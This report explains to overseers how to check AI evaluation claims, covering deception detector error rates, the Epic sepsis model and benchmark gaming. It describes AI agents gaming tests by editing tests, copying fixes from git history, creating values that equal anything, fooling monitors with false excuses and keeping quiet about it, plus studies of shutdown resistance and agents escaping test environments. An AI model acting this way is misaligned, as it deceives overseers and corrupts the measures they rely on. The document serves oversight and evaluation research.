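### Claims that models scheme

A test can also fail to support a claim that a model *does* deceive people. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

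Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming rely too much on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a visual puzzle for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticize studies for lacking control conditions. In one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. This could be a worrying sign that models hide their abilities, but it fits equally well with models following instructions. Other studies give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing itself to be shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless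 story, for example by telling a model to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, the original result may have little to do with self-preservation.

Their remaining criticisms are that researchers rarely specify what would count as evidence of scheming and use words such as "pretending" more freely than the results justify. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept some of the findings. For instance, they agree that OpenAI's o3 cheated in a chess study, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. But they object to the study's broader definition of cheating, which included unexpected moves that might just have been bad.

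Events have since weakened one of Summerfield and colleagues' objections, that the evidence came mostly from contrived stories. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite real incidents from 2026 in which AI agents escaped from their test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people. But determining whether an agent was planning to deceive anyone still requires the kind of controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

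Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of properties that could help AI systems escape human control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right property, covered all of it, and had results likely to hold outside the laboratory. Strategic deception had the most evidence, with seven ratings. Four weakly supported it, two were too flawed to count for much, and one was weak evidence against it. The overall verdict was "weakly plausible".

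That phrase could itself mislead an overseer, because in everyday English it sounds like "unlikely". Uuk and colleagues use it to grade the quality of the evidence, and they warn that it isn't an estimate of probability. Their review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it can't show what current models do. They gave no study their top rating for how well its results hold outside the laboratory, and they doubt that researchers could responsibly create conditions realistic enough to test the most dangerous behavior.

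### What the evidence supports

In February 2026, about 25 researchers met in San Francisco to discuss standards for this field. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they largely agreed on five things any serious study of a deception detector should explain: how the researchers know which statements are lies, what the detector is supposed to detect, which kinds of input they tested, how well the results carry over to other kinds, and what changes in the world would stop the method from working. An overseer can ask a vendor the same questions.

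The evidence does not support the engineer's claim that the detector catches at least 90 percent of uninstructed strategic deception. Researchers still have no set of confirmed cases on which to measure that percentage. The strongest results concern false statements, mostly from models that someone had instructed, pressured or trained to lie. AUROC also does not show how many false alarms the detector would raise in actual use.

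The evidence does support this claim: "In tests where researchers had good evidence of what a model believed, the best detectors usually scored its lies above its honest statements, but they did much worse on some kinds of lies. Nobody has yet shown that they detect strategic deception that a model wasn't instructed to carry out."

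## Working out the error rate in actual use

A detector that usually scores lies above honest statements may still be of little use to the bank. The bank needs to know how many alarms its staff will have to investigate, how many of those alarms will be correct, and how many lies the detector will miss. These numbers depend on the threshold and the base rate, so they can't be calculated from AUROC, which reflects neither. Accuracy is measured at one threshold, but a figure such as Workado's 98 percent holds only for the mix of cases in the test.

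### From three rates to a number of alarms

The calculation uses three numbers. The *hit rate*, h, is the share of lies that set off an alarm. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of honest answers that set one off. The *base rate*, b, is the share of all answers that are lies.

Among N answers, bN are lies, and the detector catches hbN of them. The other (1 − b)N answers are honest, and f(1 − b)N of those raise false alarms. *Precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore

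precision = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. The odds that an alarm is correct are h/f times the odds that an answer is a lie. If a detector catches 50 percent of lies and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, h/f is 50. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, the odds that an answer is a lie are 1 to 999, and the odds that an alarm is correct are 50 to 999, or about 1 to 20.

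### An illustrative example

We use two example detectors with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.725, close to what the fine-tuned detectors in the previous section scored on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of lie. Converting an AUROC to a hit rate requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. Only for illustration, we assume that the scores of honest answers and of lies both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same variance.

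If we measure scores in standard deviations, with the average honest answer at 0 and the average lie at d, the difference between a random lie's score and a random honest answer's score has mean d and standard deviation √2. So AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.95 gives d ≈ 2.33, and 0.725 gives d ≈ 0.85.

For a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for honest answers. With the first detector, the average lie scores right at that threshold, so the detector catches about half the lies. With the second, the threshold is 1.48 standard deviations above the average lie, so the detector catches only about 7 percent of them.

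Suppose the bank's assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. Both detectors raise about 999 false alarms on the 99,900 honest answers. The first also catches 50 lies, so about 4.8 percent of its alarms are correct. The second catches 7, so about 0.7 percent of its alarms are correct. If an employee needs five minutes to check each alarm, finding each lie takes nearly two hours of work with the first detector and about twelve with the second.

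The results change a great deal with the threshold and the base rate:

| False-alarm rate | Lies per 100,000 answers | AUROC 0.95: lies caught (precision) | AUROC 0.725: lies caught (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 85 (0.8%) | 33 (0.3%) |
| 1% | 100 | 50 (4.8%) | 7 (0.7%) |
| 0.1% | 100 | 22 (18%) | 1 (1.2%) |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 (34%) | 69 (6.5%) |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 (85%) | 693 (44%) |

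A vendor who wanted the highest accuracy on a balanced test would set the first detector's threshold halfway between the two averages. The detector would then classify about 88 percent of the test answers correctly, and the vendor could advertise that figure. At the bank, the same setting would catch 88 of the 100 lies and raise about 12,200 false alarms.

The engineer, who started with a 1 in 10 chance that the new system was deceptive, can use the same rates to work out what it means when a detector doesn't flag the system. Suppose each detector gives a single verdict on the whole system. If the first detector doesn't flag it, the chance of deception falls to about 5 percent. If the second doesn't, the chance falls only to about 9.5 percent, so she has learned almost nothing.

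The estimated hit rate depends heavily on the assumption of equal variance. With an AUROC of 0.95 and the same 1 percent false-alarm rate, the hit rate would be 75 percent if the lies' scores had twice the standard deviation of the honest answers' scores, and about 17 percent if they had half. An overseer should therefore ask the vendor for the measured hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate and use the bell curves only when nothing better is available.

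### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have more experience with this problem than banks do. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUROC of 0.63.

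The alert figures were probably more informative to hospital managers than either AUROC. According to Patient Safety Solutions' summary of the study, the model flagged 18 percent of all patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of hospitalizations, and the model raised false alarms in 17 percent of the rest. In 1,000 hospitalizations, it would therefore catch 23 of 70 sepsis cases and raise about 158 false alarms. About 13 percent of its alerts would be correct, close to the study's 12 percent; the difference is due to rounding.

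On the same figures, the model classified about 80 percent of hospitalizations correctly, while a rule that never raised an alert would have been right 93 percent of the time. The university's press release added to the confusion by saying that the model correctly sorted patients by risk "just 63% of the time". This fairly describes AUROC, but many readers will have taken it for accuracy.

Epic's figure and the university's differed partly because they labeled sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out scores that came after a clinician had already acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition. Results at other hospitals also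 varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range for outside tests of this first version from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases:

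| Health system | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Encounters with sepsis | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 17% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 12% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 6% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 4% | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, and MetroHealth's hit and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, about half its alerts would have been correct.

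The threshold score that gave a 60 percent hit rate ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have had a very different number of alerts. The 60 percent also excludes some patients, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis cases met the criteria in that period. If these count as misses, the hit rate there falls to about 42 percent.

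Precision also depends on what counts as a correct alert. In the table, an alert is correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. If sepsis had to follow within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. The bank faces a similar choice, because a vendor may count errors per statement while the bank's employees review whole conversations.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the second version's scores for 198,494 encounters with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for Medicare's quality reporting and 0.89 under the one the hospitals had used to train the model. But at thresholds that balanced hits against false alarms, precision was lower under the Medicare definition (6.8 percent) than under the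 training definition (11.4 percent), largely because the Medicare definition covered only 1.2 percent of encounters, compared with 2.9 percent for the training definition.

Dutta and colleagues note that AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. But it does depend on which patients without sepsis are in the comparison. In about 68 percent of the encounters, the patient went home after an emergency visit, and most such patients are easy to tell from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. A lie detector's AUROC can rise in the same way if the test contains thousands of answers that are easy to recognize as honest, such as "Our branch opens at nine".

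A tool with 12 or 20 percent precision can still be useful. Examining eight patients to find one case of sepsis may be a good use of a nurse's time if the hospital has enough nurses and the model finds cases they would otherwise have missed.

### Two models that tied on an index

For claims about general ability, no formula turns a test score into an error rate, and the gap can be just as wide. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then gave these two models and four others real tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged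 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain the grading in their account of an earlier round, from October. The score is the share of items on a checklist for human employees that the model's work satisfied, and 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. They warn that a score of 65 percent doesn't mean a model is 65 percent of the way to that point, since it may have met the easier items. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in that round if a person had submitted it. A score 17 points higher could mean fewer corrections, but a manager may still need someone to check the output.

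The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, each model got one attempt per task, no human help and about as much background as a new employee would get. GPT-6 Astra was then three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied at 65 percent on Epoch's tasks.

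Some of the failures would be hard for a busy manager to spot. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model grade itself.

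The models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So the claim that "no model met the standard" leaves out at least one task that a model already does.

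With so few tasks and one attempt at each, a gap of a few points could easily be luck. The results also reflect Epoch's own standards, which makes the test useful to Epoch for deciding what to automate but less useful for comparing models in general.

### Running a small local test

The hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study ran the sepsis model on every adult patient every 15 minutes for almost six months. They hid the scores from clinicians so the alerts couldn't influence the treatment that helped determine who counted as having sepsis. The bank could similarly run its detector on a month of real answers and send the alarms to a file that nobody acts on until the test is over.

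Before anyone looks at the results, the bank should write down the detector's version, the threshold, whether it is counting statements or conversations, and what its reviewers will label as a lie. Unlike most researchers, the bank can check the assistant's statements against its own account records. This establishes whether a statement was false, but not whether the assistant meant to deceive.

How many answers the reviewers have to label depends on the rate they want to estimate. For a rate expected to be about p, the number needed for a margin of error of ±m, with 95 percent confidence, is roughly

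n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

| Rate to estimate | Expected value | Margin | Cases to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,500 honest answers |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | ±0.2 points | 9,500 honest answers |
| Hit rate | 50% | ±10 points | 96 lies |
| Hit rate | 50% | ±5 points | 384 lies |

The work in the first row would take one person a few weeks. The third row is harder than it looks, because if one answer in a thousand is a lie, reviewers would have to read about 96,000 randomly chosen answers to find 96 lies.

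The formula is unreliable when a sample contains only a few errors, so it is safer to calculate an exact interval afterwards, which most statistical software can do. Suppose the bank labels only 500 honest answers, 5 of which raised alarms. The estimate is 1 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95 percent of samples.) In the example with 99,900 honest answers, that means about 330 to 2,300 false alarms, or 27 to 190 hours of work at five minutes each. That range is too wide for planning staffing, so the bank should label more answers.

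It is also easy to read too much into a sample with no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as an upper limit on p (the "rule of three"). After 300 honest answers without a false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 honest answers with no false alarms. Dutta and colleagues checked their sepsis labels by reviewing 35 random patient records. Even if all 35 were right, up to about 8 percent of the labels could have been wrong.

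Precision takes the least work to measure, because reviewers need to read only the alarms and don't need the base rate. If they read 100 randomly chosen alarms and 5 are correct, precision is probably between about 2 and 11 percent. That may be enough to reject a product whose vendor promised that most alarms would be correct.

Counting the missed lies takes the most reviewing work. In the example with the better detector, about 99,000 answers raise no alarm, and 50 of them are lies. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these answers at random will most likely find no lies, and by the rule of three there could still be about 300 among the rest. The 50 lies the detector caught might then be half of all the lies or only a seventh. Adding invented lies to the test would give a more precise estimate of the hit rate, but the estimate would probably be too high, since detectors tend to do worse on kinds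 of lie that nobody thought to include. If the bank can't afford to measure the hit rate, it can still use the detector to find some lies, but it shouldn't treat a month with few alarms as evidence that its assistant is honest.

All these intervals are valid only if the cases are independent. If one outdated fee table causes the assistant to give 40 customers the same wrong answer, those answers are closer to one lie than 40, and the true interval is wider than the one the software calculates. Dutta and colleagues allowed for this by grouping repeat visits from the same patient, and the bank could group answers by topic or by cause. They also recalculated the model's performance every week and found no drift, but they used the same version throughout. A bank whose vendor updates the detector every week would have to repeat at least the easier part of the test, reading a sample of alarms,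 after each update.

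## Checking how a system earned its score

The fifth check is to find out how a system got its score. Two coding agents can pass the same test, one by fixing a bug and the other by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Only the first would help someone with a similar bug. This check is most useful for claims that a system completes some kind of task, such as "resolves real software issues", because an agent with tools can often pass a test in several ways.

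### How rewarding a proxy leads to gaming

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a 1998 program that evolved ways of landing a simulated aircraft. The program rewarded landings for their scores, which depended only on numbers the simulator computed. One landing used a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's number format and came out as zero. That landing earned a perfect score, though it would presumably have wrecked a real aircraft.

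To predict gaming, an overseer can ask what earns the reward, what information the grader receives, and whether an easier method would produce the same information. The 1998 program gamed its score without any intent to cheat. It kept whichever candidates scored best, and a candidate that caused an overflow scored better than one that landed carefully.

Training a language model by rewarding successful attempts can have the same effect more gradually. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at coding tasks. In 95 of them it tries to solve the task, succeeding in 19. In the other 5 it writes code that recognises the test and always passes. These gamed attempts are 5 percent of all attempts but 21 percent of the 24 passes. If training makes the model repeat each approach in proportion to its share of the passes, 21 percent of the next round's attempts will be gamed, then 57 percent, then 87 percent.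 The pass rate rises from 24 to 89 percent, although the genuine attempts succeed no more often than before. Real training is more complicated, since genuine attempts also improve and developers look for loopholes to close.

The US standards agency NIST calls a solution cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. This makes cheating easier to study than lying, because nobody has to establish what the model believed.

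### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable measure of models' "ability to solve real-world software issues". The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other checks that everything else still works. The score depends only on whether each patch passes all of these tests.

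OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave unfair tests as a reason the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. Another problem described one bug, but its tests covered three.

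About 82 of the problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could solve them from the description alone, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers during training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. An unfair test like this lowers the score of a model that works only from the description, but not of one that can reproduce the answer from its training.

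OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Many have unfair tests. Others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, which reviewers considered the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks.

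### Whether anyone would use the patch

Even a patch that passes fair tests may not be good enough to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and found none ready to merge into the projects' code.

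Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests, so the result is weak evidence about passing patches. If half of such patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain no ready ones about 6 percent of the time. METR estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of further work on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

METR (2026), a larger study, gives a better estimate. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and did not know which patches people had written. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR scaled the AI results to that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half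 of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the issue. The test results and the maintainers' judgments differed widely for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models. It could complete half of the issues that take a person about 50 minutes according to the tests, but half of those that take about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. METR regards these estimates as rough.

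METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of producing mergeable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. The study included no models from 2026, and newer ones may do better. The rejected patches also mostly show a proxy failing without being gamed, since many of the agents did what the tests required, but the tests left out things that maintainers care about.

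### Finding the answer instead of working it out

An agent can also pass by copying the human fix. Software projects use a tool called git to keep a history of their changes, and some test environments accidentally include changes made after the issue was reported. NIST notes that users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents searching this history.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. AI judges read each run and recorded a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate route to affect its grade. The results for SWE-Bench Pro changed quickly from one model to the next:

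| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Part of the fall in violations among the newest models is due to the method, because a model that stops copying an answer may fail the task instead, and the task then drops out of the comparison. This explains little of the difference, though, since Fable 5 had violations on 67 percent of the 36 tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed. The models may also have had different access to git history and the internet, which is a bigger uncertainty, so Luo and colleagues don't credit the fall to better alignment.

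Other tests suggest that the problem is still widespread. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the share of solutions that used them ranged from 21 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6 percentage points. *CheatBench* (2026), which also covers mathematical research, office work and visual tasks, concludes that the leading models still have "a high propensity to cheat".

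### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Judging whether a system passed a test legitimately usually takes interpretation. ImpossibleBench avoids this by changing the tests to contradict the written task. In one problem, the task is to write a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. For one range the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Correct code therefore fails, so any code that passes has not followed the instructions.

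In the "one-off" version of each task, a single expected answer is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two tests contradict each other. The standard instructions tell the agent to follow the written description, and to stop and explain if a test is flawed. Zhong and colleagues used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve large projects, and 103 short programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. GPT-5's rate of gaming varied enormously:

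| Tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict, with an option to stop and call for a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |
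| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loose instructions | 92% |

A developer could therefore truthfully report that GPT-5 games impossible tests 1 percent of the time or 92 percent of the time, depending on the setting. The effect of a safeguard also depended on the model. The option to call for a person helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed about half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks without that option.

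Some agents edited the tests. Others were subtler: GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text it was compared with. AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the gaming on the short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. One agent got past a monitor by claiming that its wrong behavior was needed for compatibility with older software.

Results from November 2026 show large differences between current models. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured rates of 21.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8 percent for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 percent for Haiku 5.5. The models admitted what they had done in all 55 cases when Ghosh asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus volunteered it in none of 52 cases when not asked. An overseer should therefore ask an agent how it passed, and shouldn't take silence as a sign that it passed legitimately.

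*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-luna broke the rule on 7 percent of similar tasks when working alone. In teams whose instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents broke it in the first round. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to the added sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule in Vaid's experiments, even after seeing a teammate's gamed solution accepted.

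The gaming rate on impossible tasks does not show what share of a model's passes on ordinary tasks are gamed, because ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution. Some of the impossible tasks are also faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because their altered test files were broken (some couldn't run, for example). Broken tests are hard to pass even by gaming them, so including these tasks probably makes the gaming rate look too low.

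### Sakana's hundredfold speed-up

Gaming can arise from a search as well as from training. In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on Nvidia chips. The system generated many versions of each kernel, tested them for correctness and speed, and built on the best ones. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of "speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, the standard software.

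Sakana had published the kernels, so outsiders could run them. One user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, pointed to a subtle mistake in the code.

Sakana apologised within days. In its correction, reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. The system had also exploited flaws in the benchmark's tasks. In a fuller copy of the statement in *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanks an outside reader for testing the kernels.

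*KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's makers at Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a trick of this kind. A kernel does nothing, and the grader reads its "output" from a part of memory that can still hold the right answer from an earlier calculation. A search for the fastest kernel will favor this one because it skips the computation.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10 to 100 percent, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The company's researchers later described a newer system in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025). Its average speed-up on 200 of the benchmark's tasks was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times after the researchers removed the tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups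 of 50 to 120 times. The researchers also released a tougher benchmark that tests each kernel under more varied conditions.

The original kernels remained in use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels for comparison, but first had to screen out the gamed ones.

### What to ask a developer

An overseer can start by asking, "What did you reward?" The answer should cover the model's training, any search among candidate solutions, and the test itself. Sakana rewarded speed as long as a kernel passed the correctness check, so the check was the obvious place to look for a loophole. But a company that builds on someone else's model may not know how that model was trained, and a reward that looks sensible can have a loophole nobody has thought of.

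The next question is whether the system could have affected its own grading, for example by editing the tests, reading the answers, searching the internet or interfering with the timer. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models could game 323 of 1,968 agent tasks (16 percent) after seeing only the task description. A developer can't easily prove that a system had no way to affect its grading. Luo and colleagues describe a task whose git history had been sealed, but in one of seven new attempts the system still read the protected material from a copy elsewhere. Sealing the environment also can't remove answers that a model memorised in training.

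An overseer can ask who read the successful runs, because developers naturally spend more time on failures. In its 2025 study, METR checked the passing runs, discovered that the agent had sometimes found the human patch online, and excluded those runs. The maker of a lie detector can run a similar check by deleting any instruction to lie from the transcripts of lies the detector caught, then scoring them again. If the scores drop sharply, the detector was probably reacting to the instruction.

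Readers make mistakes too. Two researchers on Luo and colleagues' team independently judged whether 39 runs had passed legitimately, and they disagreed on 5. An AI judge caught all 55 cases in Ghosh's study, but those were simple tricks in short programs. Reading a model's written reasoning can also help, unless training has taught the model to leave its shortcuts out of that reasoning, as seems to have happened in a Google training run covered in the next section.

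Finally, the overseer should ask what share of the passes were legitimate. Luo and colleagues call the illegitimate share the *integrity gap* and recommend publishing it next to the score. If a model passes 80 percent of tasks and a quarter of those passes are illegitimate, it earned a score of 60 percent (0.8 × 0.75). The answer depends on what the developer counts as legitimate, and the maintainers' reviews showed that even a legitimate pass may not be useful.

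### Gaming a test and being able to do the task

A gamed score doesn't show that a system lacks the ability being tested. The model in the last example legitimately passed 60 percent of the tasks, but it might have solved some of the others if the shortcut hadn't been available. Its real success rate could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, or higher if it also failed some tasks because the tests were unfair.

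A system's score can depend heavily on how evaluators count runs in which it gamed the test. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Counting gamed runs as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

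ImpossibleBench also gives little reason to treat gaming as a sign that a model is weak. More capable models generally gamed the benchmark more often, and models tended to game impossible versions of easy tasks more than impossible versions of hard ones.

The best way to narrow the range is to close the shortcut and run the tasks again. Luo and colleagues did this with a SWE-Bench Pro task that Claude Opus 4.7 had passed by copying the fix from git history, and the model then solved it legitimately. On another task, three models had passed by downloading a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. When the researchers blocked the internet and gave each model three attempts, only Fable 5 succeeded, in one of its three attempts.

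If nobody has rerun the tasks, which figure to use depends on the decision. A company buying a coding agent should plan on the lower figure. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous should take the higher figure seriously, because a model that used a shortcut in the test may also be able to do the task without it.

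## Checking a claim that a model misbehaves less

The sixth check is for claims that an unwanted behavior has become rarer. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests how often AI agents game their tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The same week, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were "far less likely to cheat". Someone who sees only that claim can't tell whether the models cheat less than their competitors or less than their own predecessors. A comparison of current models, like Gray Swan's, supports only the claim about competitors.

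A lower count of bad behavior may mean that the model misbehaves less, that its misbehavior has become harder to notice, or that it recognized the test and behaved better than it would elsewhere.

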